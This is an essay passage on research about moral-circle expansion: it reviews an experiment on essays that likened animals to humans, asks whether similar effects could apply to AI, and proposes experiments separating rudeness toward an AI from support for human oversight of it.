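Writing essays that likened animals to humans widened students' moral circles and lowered their speciesism. The researchers assigned the essays at random, so this is good evidence that the essays caused the change, at least for the few minutes after writing.

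The result for human groups is weaker. Concern for people differed significantly between the two animal essays (p = .011), but neither differed significantly from the essay on telephones. Likening animals to humans may have raised concern for people, likening humans to animals may have lowered it, or both. Only 90 students were in this comparison, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Bastian and colleagues suggest that a wider concern for animals explains part of the increase in concern for people. But they didn't change concern for animals separately, so the essay could have increased concern for people in some other way.

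For the same thing to happen with AI, at least three further things would have to be true. First, likening AI to humans would have to make people think that AI can feel. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 49 people in the analysis, concern for animals rose partly because participants came to see them as more capable of sensation. An essay would have to convince people that a chatbot feels pain, whereas they only need reminding that a cow does. Having a body may help. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, 201 people watched videos of someone physically mistreating robots, and how humanlike the robot was determined whether they extended moral consideration to it.

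Second, concern for AI would have to spread to people. This could plausibly happen with animals, because comparing people to animals is less insulting if animals rank higher. People also call each other "robotic" as an insult, so something similar could happen with AI. But Kim and McGill's results suggest that seeing machines as closer to humans can instead make people think less of humans.

Third, more concern for AI would have to reduce people's wish to control it. Even if likening AI to humans made people kinder to both, they might still want humans to be able to switch AI off.

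### Cruelty to an AI and support for oversight

Insulting a chatbot and supporting human oversight of AI are different behaviors, so evidence about one isn't evidence about the other. A person can vote for a law that requires a human to approve what an AI does in a hospital and still be polite to chatbots, while someone who regularly insults a voice assistant may oppose all regulation of the company that makes it.

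The practice explanation also fits cruelty to AI much better than control of AI. A person who insults a chatbot every day rehearses insults they could use on a colleague, but supporting an oversight law may never involve doing anything to an AI. Those who carry out the oversight rehearse checking work and sometimes refusing permission, as careful managers do with people.

Researchers could separate the effects of authority and rudeness by varying them independently. Participants would work with an AI agent for several weeks. Half would have to approve each of its decisions, while the other half would work with it as an equal partner. Within each half, researchers would tell some participants to be polite to the AI and others to be curt. Afterwards, everyone would complete the dominance items of the SDO scale and supervise a real person on a similar task. About 780 people would be enough to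 detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations for either authority or rudeness. If only the curt participants treated the person worse, the problem would be rudeness, not control.

Researchers can't assign opinions, so testing whether *favouring* control changes people takes a different experiment, one that assigns arguments instead. One group could read that AI needs oversight because it makes dangerous mistakes, a second that it needs oversight because humans should stay on top, and a third something unrelated. If SDO rose only in the second group, that justification would be making people more domineering, and the same policy could be defended without it.
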